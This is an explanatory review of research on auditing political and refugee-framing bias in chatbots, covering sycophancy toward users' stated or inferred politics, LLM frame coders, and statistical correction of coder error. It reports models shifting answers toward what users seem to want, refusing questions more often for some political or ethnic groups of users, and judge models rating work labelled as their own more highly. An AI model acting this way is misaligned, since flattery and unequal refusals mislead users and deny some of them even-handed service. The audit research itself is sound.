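Compared with the models' answers to ordinary survey questions, pro-side wording and premises raised the average score by 0.74 points, while anti-side ones lowered it by only 0.23. The researchers can't tell from their design whether this difference comes from the models' political positions or from something else, so they don't call the larger shift toward the liberal side proof of bias.

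One possible cause is that the survey questions and the test questions ask about different things. Suppose the test questions score 0.255 points higher than the survey questions whatever their wording, and the wording then moves answers by exactly 0.485 points in either direction:

- pro side: 0.255 + 0.485 = +0.74
- anti side: 0.255 − 0.485 = −0.23

A model that adapted equally to both sides would then produce the reported figures. The accuracy of the premises could also contribute. If more of the pro-side premises were true, a model that accepted true premises and corrected false ones would move further towards the pro side.

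The biographies provide a better test because the survey questions stay the same. Compared with their answers to ideologically neutral users, six of the eight models with enough usable answers moved further for liberals than for conservatives. GPT-6 Luna, for example, moved 0.51 points towards the pro side for liberals and 0.17 points the other way for conservatives. The other two, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, moved further for conservatives. These results are some evidence of unequal adaptation, but its direction depends on the model.

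Refusal rates also differed between groups of users. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5% of questions from conservatives and 16.2% of those from liberals, most often on abortion. On immigration, the older Llama 3.1 8B initially refused 46.3% of questions from users described as Indigenous, compared with 33.3% for Hispanic users and 29.3% for white users.

### Judges disagree more about closed models

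The judge models often disagreed about written answers from the closed models. Any two judges agreed on which side an answer favored, or that it was neutral, in 70% to 78% of cases for open-weight models but only 40% to 58% for closed ones. The closed models may have hedged more, leaving the judges to decide whether a cautious answer was neutral or slightly partisan.

The average effects are still fairly reliable, since they remained positive for every model whichever judge the researchers used. Reversal rates depend much more on the judge, because a small change in score can move an answer across the midpoint. With Llama 4 Scout as the only judge, 11.3% of the closed models' written answers reversed, compared with 1.2% when the researchers used the median of the three judges' scores.

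People checked 200 of the written answers, and their consensus matched the side given by the middle score 80.5% of the time. But all 200 came from open-weight models, so we don't know how well the scores match human judgment for the closed models, where the judges disagreed most.

### Who does the model think is asking?

An audit that doesn't describe the user may still imply what kind of person is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue that models respond to the kind of person who usually asks survey questions. They call this sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

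One study gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions from three political questionnaires, changing only the introduction. For the 500 Pew Research Center questions on which the parties differed most, it checked whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans.

| Introduction | Answers closer to Democrats, range across models |
|---|---|
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view" | 85–93% |
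| None | 70–77% |
| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" | 14–43% |

On their measure of distance from each party's answers, the models moved about eight times as far for the Republican as for the Democrat.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. When the asker gave no introduction, the models chose the Democratic-leaning answer 75% of the time, not far below the 87% for a self-described progressive. When the models described the likely asker, 94% of their descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or similar figure. Introducing the asker as a university researcher hardly changed the answers, which is consistent with the models having already assumed one.

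This is good evidence that a missing introduction isn't a neutral condition, but it doesn't show that the models assume a left-wing auditor. When asked who the likely asker was, they gave an average rating of 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), close to the midpoint. They may instead have treated the Democratic-leaning answer as correct and assumed that a researcher would want it.

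An introduction such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could sound like a request to answer as a conservative Republican would. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that some of the effect probably comes from models following such an instruction. A refugee audit could reduce the ambiguity by using "I am a conservative Republican. What do you think?" instead.

### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

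Most models in POLI-SHIFT changed their answers more for liberal users, while all six models tested by Törnberg and Schimmel changed theirs more for conservative users. The choice of questions may explain much of the difference, because Törnberg and Schimmel used questions that the models already tended to answer like Democrats. If a model gives a Democratic-leaning answer 75% of the time, that share can rise by at most 25 points but can fall by up to 75.

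They found some support for this explanation. The models that leaned furthest left without an introduction moved most for the Republican and least for the Democrat. However, they had only six models and calculated each model's movement from its starting score, which can create such a pattern by itself.

Neither result necessarily holds for refugees. One of the questionnaires used, the Political Compass Test, has 62 statements, and only one is about immigrants: "First-generation immigrants can never be fully integrated within their new country." An auditor therefore has to measure adaptation on the audit's own questions.

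### Which users do models yield to?

People can also reveal their politics through their arguments. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models accept arguments from the left more readily than arguments from the right. The researchers turned 5,376 debates from Debate.org into conversations with language models, and ran about 150,000 more conversations with simulated users. They tested four models, all versions of Qwen or Llama.

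The main measure was adoption, meaning that the model accepted or strengthened the user's argument. In conversations that each involved one Debate.org user, models ended up adopting the arguments of 39.0% of left-wing users, 15.5% of right-wing users and 3.3% of radical right users. Some of this gap could come from the positions users defended or the quality of their arguments.

The simulated debates partly separate these explanations. Users from across the political spectrum defended the same position, each with arguments typical of their side. A left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user opposes it as government overreach. The final adoption rates were as follows:

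| Position defended | Left-wing user | Radical right user |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 80.1% | 45.9% |
| Conservative | 37.0% | 10.8% |

Both the user's position and the type of argument affected adoption. After controlling for factors such as the user's apparent expertise, adoption was 13.6 percentage points higher for left-wing users than for ordinary right-wing users. The order was the same when two opposing users argued in one conversation, so the difference isn't simply a habit of agreeing with whoever is speaking.

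The researchers describe this as greater receptiveness to left-leaning users. But in these debates, a user's arguments reveal their politics, so the models may have favoured certain arguments rather than certain users. That would be the more interesting result for a frame audit. Two users could oppose a higher refugee limit, one because employers would exploit the newcomers and the other because the newcomers would threaten national culture. If a model yielded more often to the first user, it would be favouring a victim frame over a threat frame, even though both users wanted the same policy.

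An auditor could separate the effect of the user's politics from the effect of the argument by having a self-described liberal and a self-described conservative make identical arguments. The audit should also include longer conversations. Over five turns, adoption of conservative positions rose from 7.3% to 26.7% and adoption of progressive ones from 40.3% to 68.4%, and an audit that stops after one answer would miss most of this change.

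The pattern can change with a model's training data. Elbouanani and colleagues trained two Qwen models further on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. For the smaller model, the advantage of left-wing over right-wing users was 13.1 points after training on Wikipedia and −1.2 after training on Grokipedia. For the larger model, the figures were 8.6 and 0.1. Both sets of articles covered the same 52,304 subjects, so the difference must come from how the two encyclopedias described them.

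### ChatGPT with its memory on and off

Most people don't state their ideology when they ask a question, but ChatGPT can infer personal characteristics and retain users' opinions through its memory and custom instructions, as *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) explains. A test run on a blank account would not capture this.

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) therefore used real accounts. Its *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit with 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, from 31 October to 3 November, just before the midterm elections. Participants told the researchers about their politics, but the researchers did not tell ChatGPT. A browser extension sent the same election questions through each account, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

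The repeated answers allowed the researchers to separate the effect of memory from random variation:

effect of memory = average difference between memory-on and memory-off answers − average difference between two memory-off answers

The researchers found that memory changed answers by about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale of partisan slant, or 0.12 standard deviations, beyond the usual variation between answers without memory. For example, if two answers without memory typically differ by 0.5 points, and answers with and without memory differ by 0.6, memory accounts for only the extra 0.1. With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party.

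When users asked ChatGPT for voting advice, the two judge models found an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers. CITP attributes the slant to what the answers emphasised, because sources and tone hardly differed. Frame coding could detect such differences in emphasis. According to an earlier version of CITP's write-up, quoted by Tameez (2026) in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* for Nieman Lab, answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

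These effects are far smaller than those of a stated ideology in POLI-SHIFT, though the models, questions and scales all differ. Many users may have told ChatGPT little about their politics, so the effect could be larger than average for people who often discuss politics with it. The results are preliminary, and turning memory off doesn't make a user anonymous, since the model often still has access to the person's name and approximate location.

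### What a refugee audit should vary

An audit should vary the terminology, the premise and the user's stated politics separately, and include a plain version of each. Three versions of each give every question 27 forms (3 × 3 × 3). The underlying question must be the same in the plain form as in the others, so that the auditor can measure how answers shift in both directions without the problem that complicated POLI-SHIFT's baseline.

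A prompt that doesn't say who the user is can suggest a researcher, so the auditor should also test prompts that introduce the user as various ordinary people. Törnberg and Schimmel tested a student doing homework, a retiree and an "ordinary American". These introductions had small effects compared with that of the conservative Republican, which suggests that they can provide a reasonable range for the baseline. Some tests should use real accounts with memory, and some should continue for several turns.

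The results should show the answers to each group of users separately. In this invented example, three models use threat frames equally often when given no information about the user.

| Share of answers with a threat frame | Liberal user | Politics not stated | Conservative user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Model B | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Model C | 18% | 20% | 40% |

A standard audit would report 20% for all three models, even though Model A doesn't adapt to the user's politics, Model B adapts equally to liberals and conservatives, and Model C adapts ten times as much to conservatives as to liberals.

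Whether Model C favours conservatives depends on how the auditor thinks a chatbot should answer. Conservatives get better service if it should discuss refugees in the terms each user prefers, but worse service if it should give everyone a similar picture of refugees, because the model exaggerates the frame that conservatives are already more likely to use.

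## Language models as coders of migration frames

An audit with this many versions of each question soon produces too many answers for people to code by hand. Twenty questions in 27 forms, put to ten chatbots five times each, produce 27,000 answers. Researchers therefore often have a language model apply the codebook, as they did with parliamentary statements and search passages. This is fast and cheap, but the model may make more mistakes with one side's answers than with the other's, which can look like a partisan asymmetry in the chatbots.

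### A small model that gives its reasons

*Framing Migration News with LLMs* (Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics card. The model chose the main frame of American news texts about immigration from a list of 14 frames not specific to any issue, including economics, morality, legality, and security and defence. The texts averaged about 250 words and came from the Media Frames Corpus, where students had already labelled each text's main frame.

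The researchers drew two sets of 700 texts from the 5,933 available. One kept the natural mix of frames and the other had 50 texts for each frame. The prompt gave the model the definitions and four steps:

1. Summarise the text's core message in one or two sentences.
2. Name at least two frames that could fit.
3. Explain why one fits best and the others fit less well, using keywords from the definitions.
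4. Give only the name of the chosen frame.

They compared this with a prompt that had no examples and one that had five.

| Prompt | Same label as the students, equal mix | Same label, natural mix | F1, equal mix | F1, natural mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 28% | 40% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Five examples | 28% | 41% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Step by step | 36% | 42% | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Guessing would match about 7% of the labels in the equal mix. In the natural mix, a coder can score well by favouring common frames. The step-by-step prompt gained only one or two points in that mix, or about 7 to 14 texts out of 700. Many mismatches involved closely related frames. For example, of the 50 texts that the students had labelled "policy", the model labelled 17 "political".

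These scores are too low for an audit, but they come from a small model released in 2024 and are weak evidence of what current models can do. The choice of frames is a more lasting problem. In one text, the writer objects to a GPS device that helps people cross the US border safely. The model considered security and chose legality, while one human reader chose morality because the main concern was saving lives. None of these labels records whether the text presents the migrants as lawbreakers or as people in danger.

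### Ten readers judge the reasons

The researchers also asked ten people, mostly graduate students, to read ten of the texts. Each person first chose a frame. Once that choice was locked, they saw the model's explanation and rated whether its arguments made sense, on a scale from 1 to 5. People who had chosen a different frame from the model's then rated how willing they were to change their choice.

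Alonso del Barrio and colleagues report an average of 4.1 for the explanations, but 4.1 is the median of the averages for individual texts, which range from 2.7 to 4.5. The mean of those averages is 3.9.

The readers found the explanations sensible more often than they agreed with the labels, so a sensible explanation is weak evidence that a label is right. They had chosen the model's frame in only 36 of the 100 cases. In the other 64, their willingness to change averaged 2.9, just below the midpoint. For two of the texts, none of the ten readers had chosen the model's frame, yet they rated its reasons 3.1 and 3.6 on average.

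The readers matched the students' original labels even less often, in 32 of the 100 cases. This rate isn't typical, because the researchers had picked five texts specifically because the model and the students disagreed on them. But together the ten readers chose between three and six different frames for each text, which suggests that part of the model's low score comes from the task itself, since many texts don't have one obvious main frame.

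A model's explanation can help a person notice a frame they missed. One reader who had first seen a moral issue said the explanation made them think more about the legal consequences. But in an audit, people who read a model's reasons before checking its labels may adopt its mistakes, so they should label the answers themselves first, as these readers did.

### From garbled labels to shared mistakes

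Earlier models often answered with frames that weren't on the list they were given. *A Study on Scaling Up Multilingual News Framing Analysis* (Akter and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested three general-purpose models on news sentences and headlines about immigration and same-sex marriage, with 15 frames to choose from. Mistral 7B matched 35% of the labels, Falcon 40B 23% and Llama 2 70B 22%. A much smaller RoBERTa classifier, trained for the task, matched 73%.

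Their list of errors includes several immigration headlines:

| Headline | Correct label | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Detention of refugees in Texas OK'd" | Crime and punishment | Llama 2 gave a garbled sentence in favour of "external regulation and reputation" |
| "3 prison guards guilty of abuse of immigrants" | Crime and punishment | Falcon wrote "Prison guards guilty" |
| "Disorder on the border" | Security and defence | Mistral chose the right frame but wrote a full sentence, against instructions |

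Llama 2 also invented a frame called "External Regulatory and Renown". A program can easily catch such errors by rejecting any answer that isn't on the list.

Newer models usually return a valid label, so someone has to read the text to notice a mistake. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods of coding issue-specific frames in 3,314 American news articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic. Human coders consistently did better than the generative language models, and smaller language models sometimes did too.

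In *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection*, Sobhy (2026) used three newer open-weight models (gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B) to label 10,000 French headlines by majority vote. One label marked wording that presents someone or something as a threat, whether or not the headline is about migrants. Two people then coded 499 of the headlines without seeing the models' labels.

The models found 86% of the threat headlines that the people had found. But the people agreed with only 42% of the headlines that the models marked as threats. The ratio of these figures shows how much the models overcounted:

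models' count ÷ people's count = recall ÷ precision = 0.857 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 2

In a second sample of 350 headlines, the models overcounted by a factor of about 1.5.

A majority vote doesn't remove a mistake that the models share. On threats, two models agreed about as well as the two people did (kappa was 0.62 and 0.61), but a model and a person agreed less (0.49). The models seem to have used a similar standard for what counts as a threat, which was broader than the people's. An auditor who checked one model's labels only against another's could easily mistake this agreement for accuracy.

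All three models labeled a *Le Parisien* headline as containing a threat. The headline reported that the politician Yaël Braun-Pivet was uncomfortable with François Bayrou's remarks about a "sense of submersion" by migrants, so it quoted the threatening phrase while reporting an objection to it.

### When the coder knows who is speaking

A model's labels can also depend on who a text is attributed to. *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. The models labelled each statement as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. Only the party name changed between versions, so "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could be attributed to the Greens ("We Greens stand for…") or to the far-right Freedom Party.

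Adding the Greens' name to a statement made a positive label 13.9 percentage points more likely than giving no party name, and adding the Freedom Party's name made a negative label 17.2 points more likely. The names of the centre-left and centre-right parties also shifted the labels, but by less. Human coders in an earlier experiment with the same statements had reacted only to the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party. Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect.

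The party name can help a coder interpret an ambiguous statement. "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" could mean helping them or deporting them, and knowing the speaker's party makes one reading more likely. That may be useful in a study of what parties want. But a frame audit measures what the answers contain, and a coder that associates one party with threat frames may find them where there are none.

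Party names also affected how well GPT-4o matched the human coders. Its alpha with the human coders was 0.68 when statements carried the centre-left party's name and 0.37 when they carried the Freedom Party's. The human coders saw the party names too, so their own reactions may explain part of the difference. The two Llama models showed no significant difference. This is good evidence that a coder's reliability can depend on a statement's apparent source, but it concerns tone, and the effect on frame labels could be larger or smaller.

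Source descriptions other than party names can also bias a model's ratings. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements under ten descriptions of the source, for a total of 192,000 ratings. When the source was "a person from China", DeepSeek Reasoner's average agreement was 6.2 percentage points lower than with no source, and 24.4 points lower for statements about international relations. It rated its agreement with one text in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when told that "a person" had written it, and at 0% when told that "a person from China" had.

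In that case, the model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to follow the government's position. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) interprets such examples as a sign that models check whether a view fits its supposed author. This is a plausible alternative to hostility towards the author, but under either explanation the rating depends on more than the text.

In a chatbot audit, the source might be the chatbot's name. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that judge models gave average scores of about 4.9 to work labelled as their own and 4.5 to work labelled as another's, regardless of who had produced it. But in *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 higher when the label named a rival. An auditor therefore can't correct for this bias by subtracting a fixed bonus for a model's own work.

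Removing the chatbot's name, the user's stated politics and any revealing file names before coding reduces the risk of biased labels, but the text itself may still reveal the source. Törnberg (2025), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, found that GPT-4 could identify an American politician's party from a single tweet with 93.4% accuracy. To test for this bias directly, researchers can have the coder label some answers twice, once described as written for a liberal and once as written for a conservative, and count how many labels change.

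### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 answers to liberal users (set A) and 10,000 to conservative users (set B). In each set, 30% of the answers contain a threat frame. The model that codes the answers detects 90% of the threat frames in set A but only 60% in set B. In both sets, it also wrongly codes 5% of the answers without a threat frame as having one.

| | Set A | Set B |
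|---|---|---|
| Answers with a threat frame | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Threat frames the coder finds | 2,700 | 1,800 |
| False alarms | 350 | 350 |
| Total the coder reports | 3,050 (30.5%) | 2,150 (21.5%) |
| Correct labels | 93.5% | 84.5% |

Although the coder is 89% accurate on average, its labels show a gap of nine percentage points where there is none. The false gap would remain even with a million answers, because the coder's mistakes don't cancel out.

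A coder might miss more threat frames in one set of answers because they are less explicit there. A classifier that Sobhy trained on the models' labels missed the threat in a headline about an "explosion" in immigration, with asylum applications up more than 30%. Sobhy suggests that the statistics hid the metaphor. If a chatbot called refugees dangerous in one set of answers and gave alarming figures about them in the other, a coder could similarly miss the threat in the second set.

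Error rates often differ between groups of texts. The classifier for immigration tweets did better on conservatives' tweets than on liberals', and the POLI-SHIFT judges disagreed more about closed models' answers. Accuracy also varies by language. Akter and Anastasopoulos trained a multilingual classifier that averaged 46% accuracy, with 72% in English and 25.5% in Chinese.

A model also needs to be tested on the data it will code, because a good score on someone else's data may not carry over. *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance* (Ng, Cruickshank and Lee, 2025) found that models' accuracy at labelling stance differed mainly between datasets, and was lower when it was less clear whom or what a statement was about.

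### Recovering the true share

The auditor can correct the reported shares using the coder's sensitivity and specificity in each set. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of answers with the frame that the coder marks. Here it is 90% in set A and 60% in set B. Specificity is the share of answers without the frame that the coder leaves unmarked. It is 95% in both sets, because the false alarm rate is 5%.

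The reported share, *r*, combines the frames the coder finds with its false alarms. If *p* is the true share, then

r = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms with *p* gives

r = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for *p* gives the correction:

p = (r + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the two sets, this works out as follows:

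- Set A: (0.305 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.255 ÷ 0.85 = 0.30
- Set B: (0.215 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.165 ÷ 0.55 = 0.30

Both true shares are 30%, and the gap disappears.

The auditor must measure the coder's sensitivity and specificity separately for each set. Correcting both sets with the average sensitivity of 75% would give shares of 36.4% and 23.6%. This would widen the false gap from nine points to almost 13, so a correction based on average accuracy can be worse than no correction.

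Precision can't replace sensitivity and specificity, because it also depends on how common the frame is. Sobhy shows this with a formula from the computer scientist Charles Elkan. The trained classifier's precision for emotionally loaded words was 73% in the sample that Sobhy used to tune it, where 24% of headlines contained such words. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its estimated precision fell to 64% in the full collection, where 17% of headlines did.

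The correction is unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero. It can also give impossible results, such as a negative percentage. If the coder reported threat frames in only 3% of set B, the formula would give −3.6%. With this many answers, that would suggest the assumed error rates were wrong for set B.

### How many answers people need to code

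In a real audit, the coder's sensitivity and specificity aren't known in advance, so people have to estimate them by coding a random sample of answers from each set without seeing the model's labels. The sample must include answers that the model left unmarked, since those contain the frames it missed. Ideally, two people code every answer independently and then settle their disagreements.

With 400 answers from each set, about 120 in each would have a threat frame. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for three ways of using those labels.

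| Method | Set A | Set B | Gap between the sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the 400 human labels | ±4.5 | ±4.5 | ±6.4 |
| Correct with sensitivity and specificity | ±2.8 | ±5.8 | ±6.4 |
| Add the average error in the sample | ±2.5 | ±3.8 | ±4.5 |

In set B, correcting with sensitivity and specificity gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the model. The sensitivity estimate comes from only about 120 answers, and dividing by 0.55 magnifies its error.

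The third method avoids that division. It compares the people's labels with the model's on the same sample and adds the difference to the model's result for the full set:

corrected share = model's share in full set + (people's share in sample − model's share in sample)

If the sample of set B matches the full set exactly, this gives 21.5% + (30% − 21.5%) = 30%. If the sample contains too many threat frames, that would usually raise both the people's share and the model's, so much of the sampling error cancels out. With only 100 answers from each set, the margin for the gap would still be about ±9 points, too wide to rule out a real gap almost as large as the false one.

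If a frame is rare, a random sample may contain too few examples. People can then code a larger proportion of the answers that the model marked as containing the frame, as long as they weight each answer to account for its chance of selection.

The correction with sensitivity and specificity is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The third method is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Design-based supervised learning, which Naoki Egami and colleagues proposed the same year, applies a similar idea to social science data labeled by language models.

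All of them treat the human labels as correct, so they reproduce any bias in those labels. The Austrian experiment found that people, too, judged statements about immigration more negatively when the statements were attributed to the Freedom Party. The people who code the sample should therefore not know which chatbot wrote an answer or what the user's politics were.

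## A frame audit of refugee answers, worked through with numbers

An auditor can measure how often each frame appears by coding a chatbot's answers and correcting the counts for the coder's mistakes. To judge whether those frequencies are appropriate, the auditor also needs a standard for how often each frame should appear. There are several reasonable standards, and a chatbot can do well on one and badly on another.

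The audit below compares two chatbots, Model A and Model B. Both are invented, as are all of the audit's figures. It uses 240 questions about refugees, each in a left-worded and a right-worded version, such as:

- "Should our town welcome the refugee families that the government plans to house here?"
- "Should our town put up with the refugees that the government plans to dump here?"

Both versions are about the same decision. Each model answers each version five times, for a total of 1,200 answers per version. Coders label the frame in every sentence, and an answer's main frame is the one that takes up the most sentences.

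### Stated, attributed and rebutted frames

The newspaper codebooks recorded whether an article contained a frame, whoever voiced it. This works less well for chatbots, which often list what each side says before they say anything themselves. An audit needs to separate three uses of a frame:

| Code | Invented example of a threat frame |
|---|---|
| Stated | "Refugees are draining the town's budget." |
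| Attributed | "Opponents say that refugees are draining the town's budget." |
| Rebutted | "Opponents say that refugees are draining the town's budget, but the government pays the full cost." |

Suppose that coders find 100 victim frames and 100 threat frames in a chatbot's answers:

| | Victim frames | Threat frames |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 75 | 20 |
| Attributed | 20 | 50 |
| Rebutted | 5 | 30 |
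| Total | 100 | 100 |

These answers mostly present the victim frame as fact and the threat frame as someone's opinion, often a mistaken one. A newspaper-style count would not show this difference because it would use only the bottom row, where the two frames balance exactly.

The problem in the table is that the chatbot attributes one side's frames far more often than the other's. Attribution isn't a fault in itself. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) defines a neutral article partly as one that separates facts from opinions and doesn't state seriously contested claims as facts.

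Some sentences need two codes. "Refugees are not criminals but people running from them" rebuts a threat frame and states a victim frame.

The frame shares in the rest of this audit count only stated frames. The auditor should also calculate the shares for attributed frames, because a chatbot that always writes "supporters say" and "opponents say" would have hardly any stated frames to count.

### Counting refusals

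A newspaper that declines to cover a story leaves nothing to code, but a chatbot's refusal is a response that a user reads. Leaving refusals out can hide unequal treatment. Imagine a Model C that gets 100 left-worded and 100 right-worded questions:

| | Victim | Threat | Welcome | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-worded | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Right-worded | 30 | 12 | 18 | 40 |

Among the questions Model C answers, the frame shares are the same for both wordings (50%, 20% and 30%), but it refuses to answer 40 of the right-worded questions and none of the left-worded ones.

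Refusals can also be partial. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of how chatbots' neutrality changes with the language of the prompt, rates compliance on five levels instead of two. It separately rates hedging (caveats, opposing arguments and statements of uncertainty) and reports the difference between the two sides on each score. In a refugee audit, this would reveal a chatbot that answers both sides but adds far more caveats to one side's answers.

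The auditor also needs to count answers without a frame separately. If a quarter of the answers state no frame or are refusals, the auditor needs about 320 questions instead of 240 to get 1,200 framed answers per wording.

### Four standards

The simplest standard is that both sides should get the same answer. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses a version of this standard. A chatbot may pick up the tone of a slanted question, but the slant shouldn't affect its arguments, the range of views it covers or the facts it relies on. The test has about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. For the US border, the charged liberal prompt mentions children who die seeking asylum, and the charged conservative prompt describes an invasion. Across OpenAI's models, strongly charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity more than strongly charged conservative ones.

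The milder border prompts show a weakness of this standard. One is about why conservatives oppose immigrants coming from the southern border, and another is about the biggest costs of an open border. A good answer to the second will say more about costs, so an auditor can demand the same answer only when the two prompts are versions of the same question.

Equal care is a looser standard, which lets the answers differ as long as the chatbot presents each side's frames equally well. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes such a test, with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing perspectives. A judge model compares the depth, engagement and strength of evidence in each pair of answers. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. Five of the six models tested, all since superseded, scored between 89% and 97%, while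 Llama 4 scored 66%.

Anthropic also wants Claude to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. In answers about refugees, someone worried about crime should recognise their own worry in the chatbot's threat frame, not a caricature of it. Anthropic warns that a stricter comparison makes it harder for any model to pass, so a score of 95% means little without the scoring rules.

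The third standard compares the chatbot's answers with a reference mix, which sets how often each frame should appear. The mix could come from party speeches or newspapers, for example. In this audit it is 40% victim, 35% threat and 25% welcome.

An audit has to justify its reference mix. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, point out that researchers often compare models with the spread of public opinion, although nobody argues that this spread is neutral. The choice is easier when the chatbot summarises an article, because the article can serve as the reference. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) took this approach and found that 10% of neutral articles about immigration got a left-leaning summary and 2% got a right-leaning one.

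Finally, fidelity to evidence concerns whether the factual claims behind a frame are true. If an answer says that refugees are draining the town's budget, that claim has to be checked against the budget. This standard can rule out individual claims, but it still allows many mixes of frames. For example, war may have driven a family from its home, and housing that family may cost money. A chatbot could mention either fact without the other and still be accurate.

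An auditor who uses a judge model should check that it applies the chosen standard. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* gave its judges a detailed definition of neutrality, then repeated part of the test without it. The judges gave identical ratings in 86% of cases. They may have already been using a similar definition, or the definition may have had little effect on them.

### The distance between two mixes

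The same-answer and reference standards both require a number for how far apart two mixes are. A convenient one is half the sum of the absolute differences, known as the total variation distance:

distance = (|difference in victim share| + |difference in threat share| + |difference in welcome share|) ÷ 2

The result is the percentage of answers whose main frame would have to change to turn one mix into the other. The formula divides by two because each changed answer is counted twice, once in the frame it leaves and once in the frame it joins.

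The two models have these mixes:

| | Victim | Threat | Welcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Model A, both wordings | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Model B, left-worded | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Model B, right-worded | 35% | 40% | 25% |

Model A gives everyone the same mix, so the distance between its two wordings is 0. Its distance from the reference is (10 + 15 + 5) ÷ 2, or 15. For Model B, the distance between the wordings is (25 + 30 + 5) ÷ 2, or 30.

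Model B's distance from the reference depends on whether the auditor averages the two mixes or their distances. Averaging the mixes gives 47.5% victim, 25% threat and 27.5% welcome frames. That is (7.5 + 10 + 2.5) ÷ 2 = 10 points from the reference, so Model B looks closer than Model A. But measured separately, the left-worded answers are 25 points away and the right-worded ones are 5 points away. Those distances average 15 points, the same as for Model A.

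Pooling makes Model B look better because it uses too few threat frames for one wording and slightly too many for the other, and these errors partly cancel out. The pooled distance describes the chatbot's output as a whole, which might interest someone studying its effect on public debate. The separate distances are more informative about what individual users read.

### How the standards conflict

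To complete the comparison, suppose that Model A gives evidence for 80% of its victim frames but only 50% of its threat frames, while Model B gives evidence for 70% of each. Fact-checkers find that 2% of Model A's checkable claims are false, compared with 8% of Model B's. Lower numbers are better throughout:

| Standard | Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | Distance between wordings | 0 | 30 |
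| Equal care | Gap between victim and threat frames in how often evidence supports them | 30 | 0 |
| Reference mix | Distance of pooled mix from reference | 15 | 10 |
| Fidelity to evidence | False claims | 2% | 8% |

Each model does better on two standards. Adding up the rows wouldn't show which model is better overall, because points of distance and percentages of false claims measure different things.

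The ranking by distance from the reference mix is also sensitive to the choice of reference. With a reference of 55% victim, 15% threat and 30% welcome frames, Model A would be 5 away and Model B's pooled mix would still be 10 away. An auditor could reverse the result by choosing a different decade of party speeches, so the auditor must choose the reference before seeing the answers.

Some of these conflicts are avoidable, since a chatbot that gave everyone the reference mix would score 0 on both distances. The conflict with fidelity is harder to avoid. If 5 of the reference's 35 percentage points of threat frames rested on false claims, a chatbot that left out those claims but otherwise copied the reference would have a mix of about 42%, 32% and 26%, roughly 3 points from the reference. It would score worse than a chatbot that repeated the false claims.

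*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) concludes that full neutrality is unattainable and not always desirable, but that approximations are still worthwhile. One way to choose an approximation is to let the type of question decide. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), senior experts helped to design a flowchart that first sorts prompts by type and then applies a different standard to each type. A refugee audit could do likewise:

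| Request | Main standard |
|---|---|
| "How many refugees came last year?" | Fidelity to evidence |
| "Write a speech against the new refugee centre" | Equal care, compared with a speech in favour |
| "Should our town take refugees?" | Same answer for both wordings |
| "What do people say about refugees?" | Reference mix |

This stops an auditor from penalising a chatbot for writing a one-sided speech when the user asked for one. It doesn't remove every conflict, since a speech can contain false claims too.

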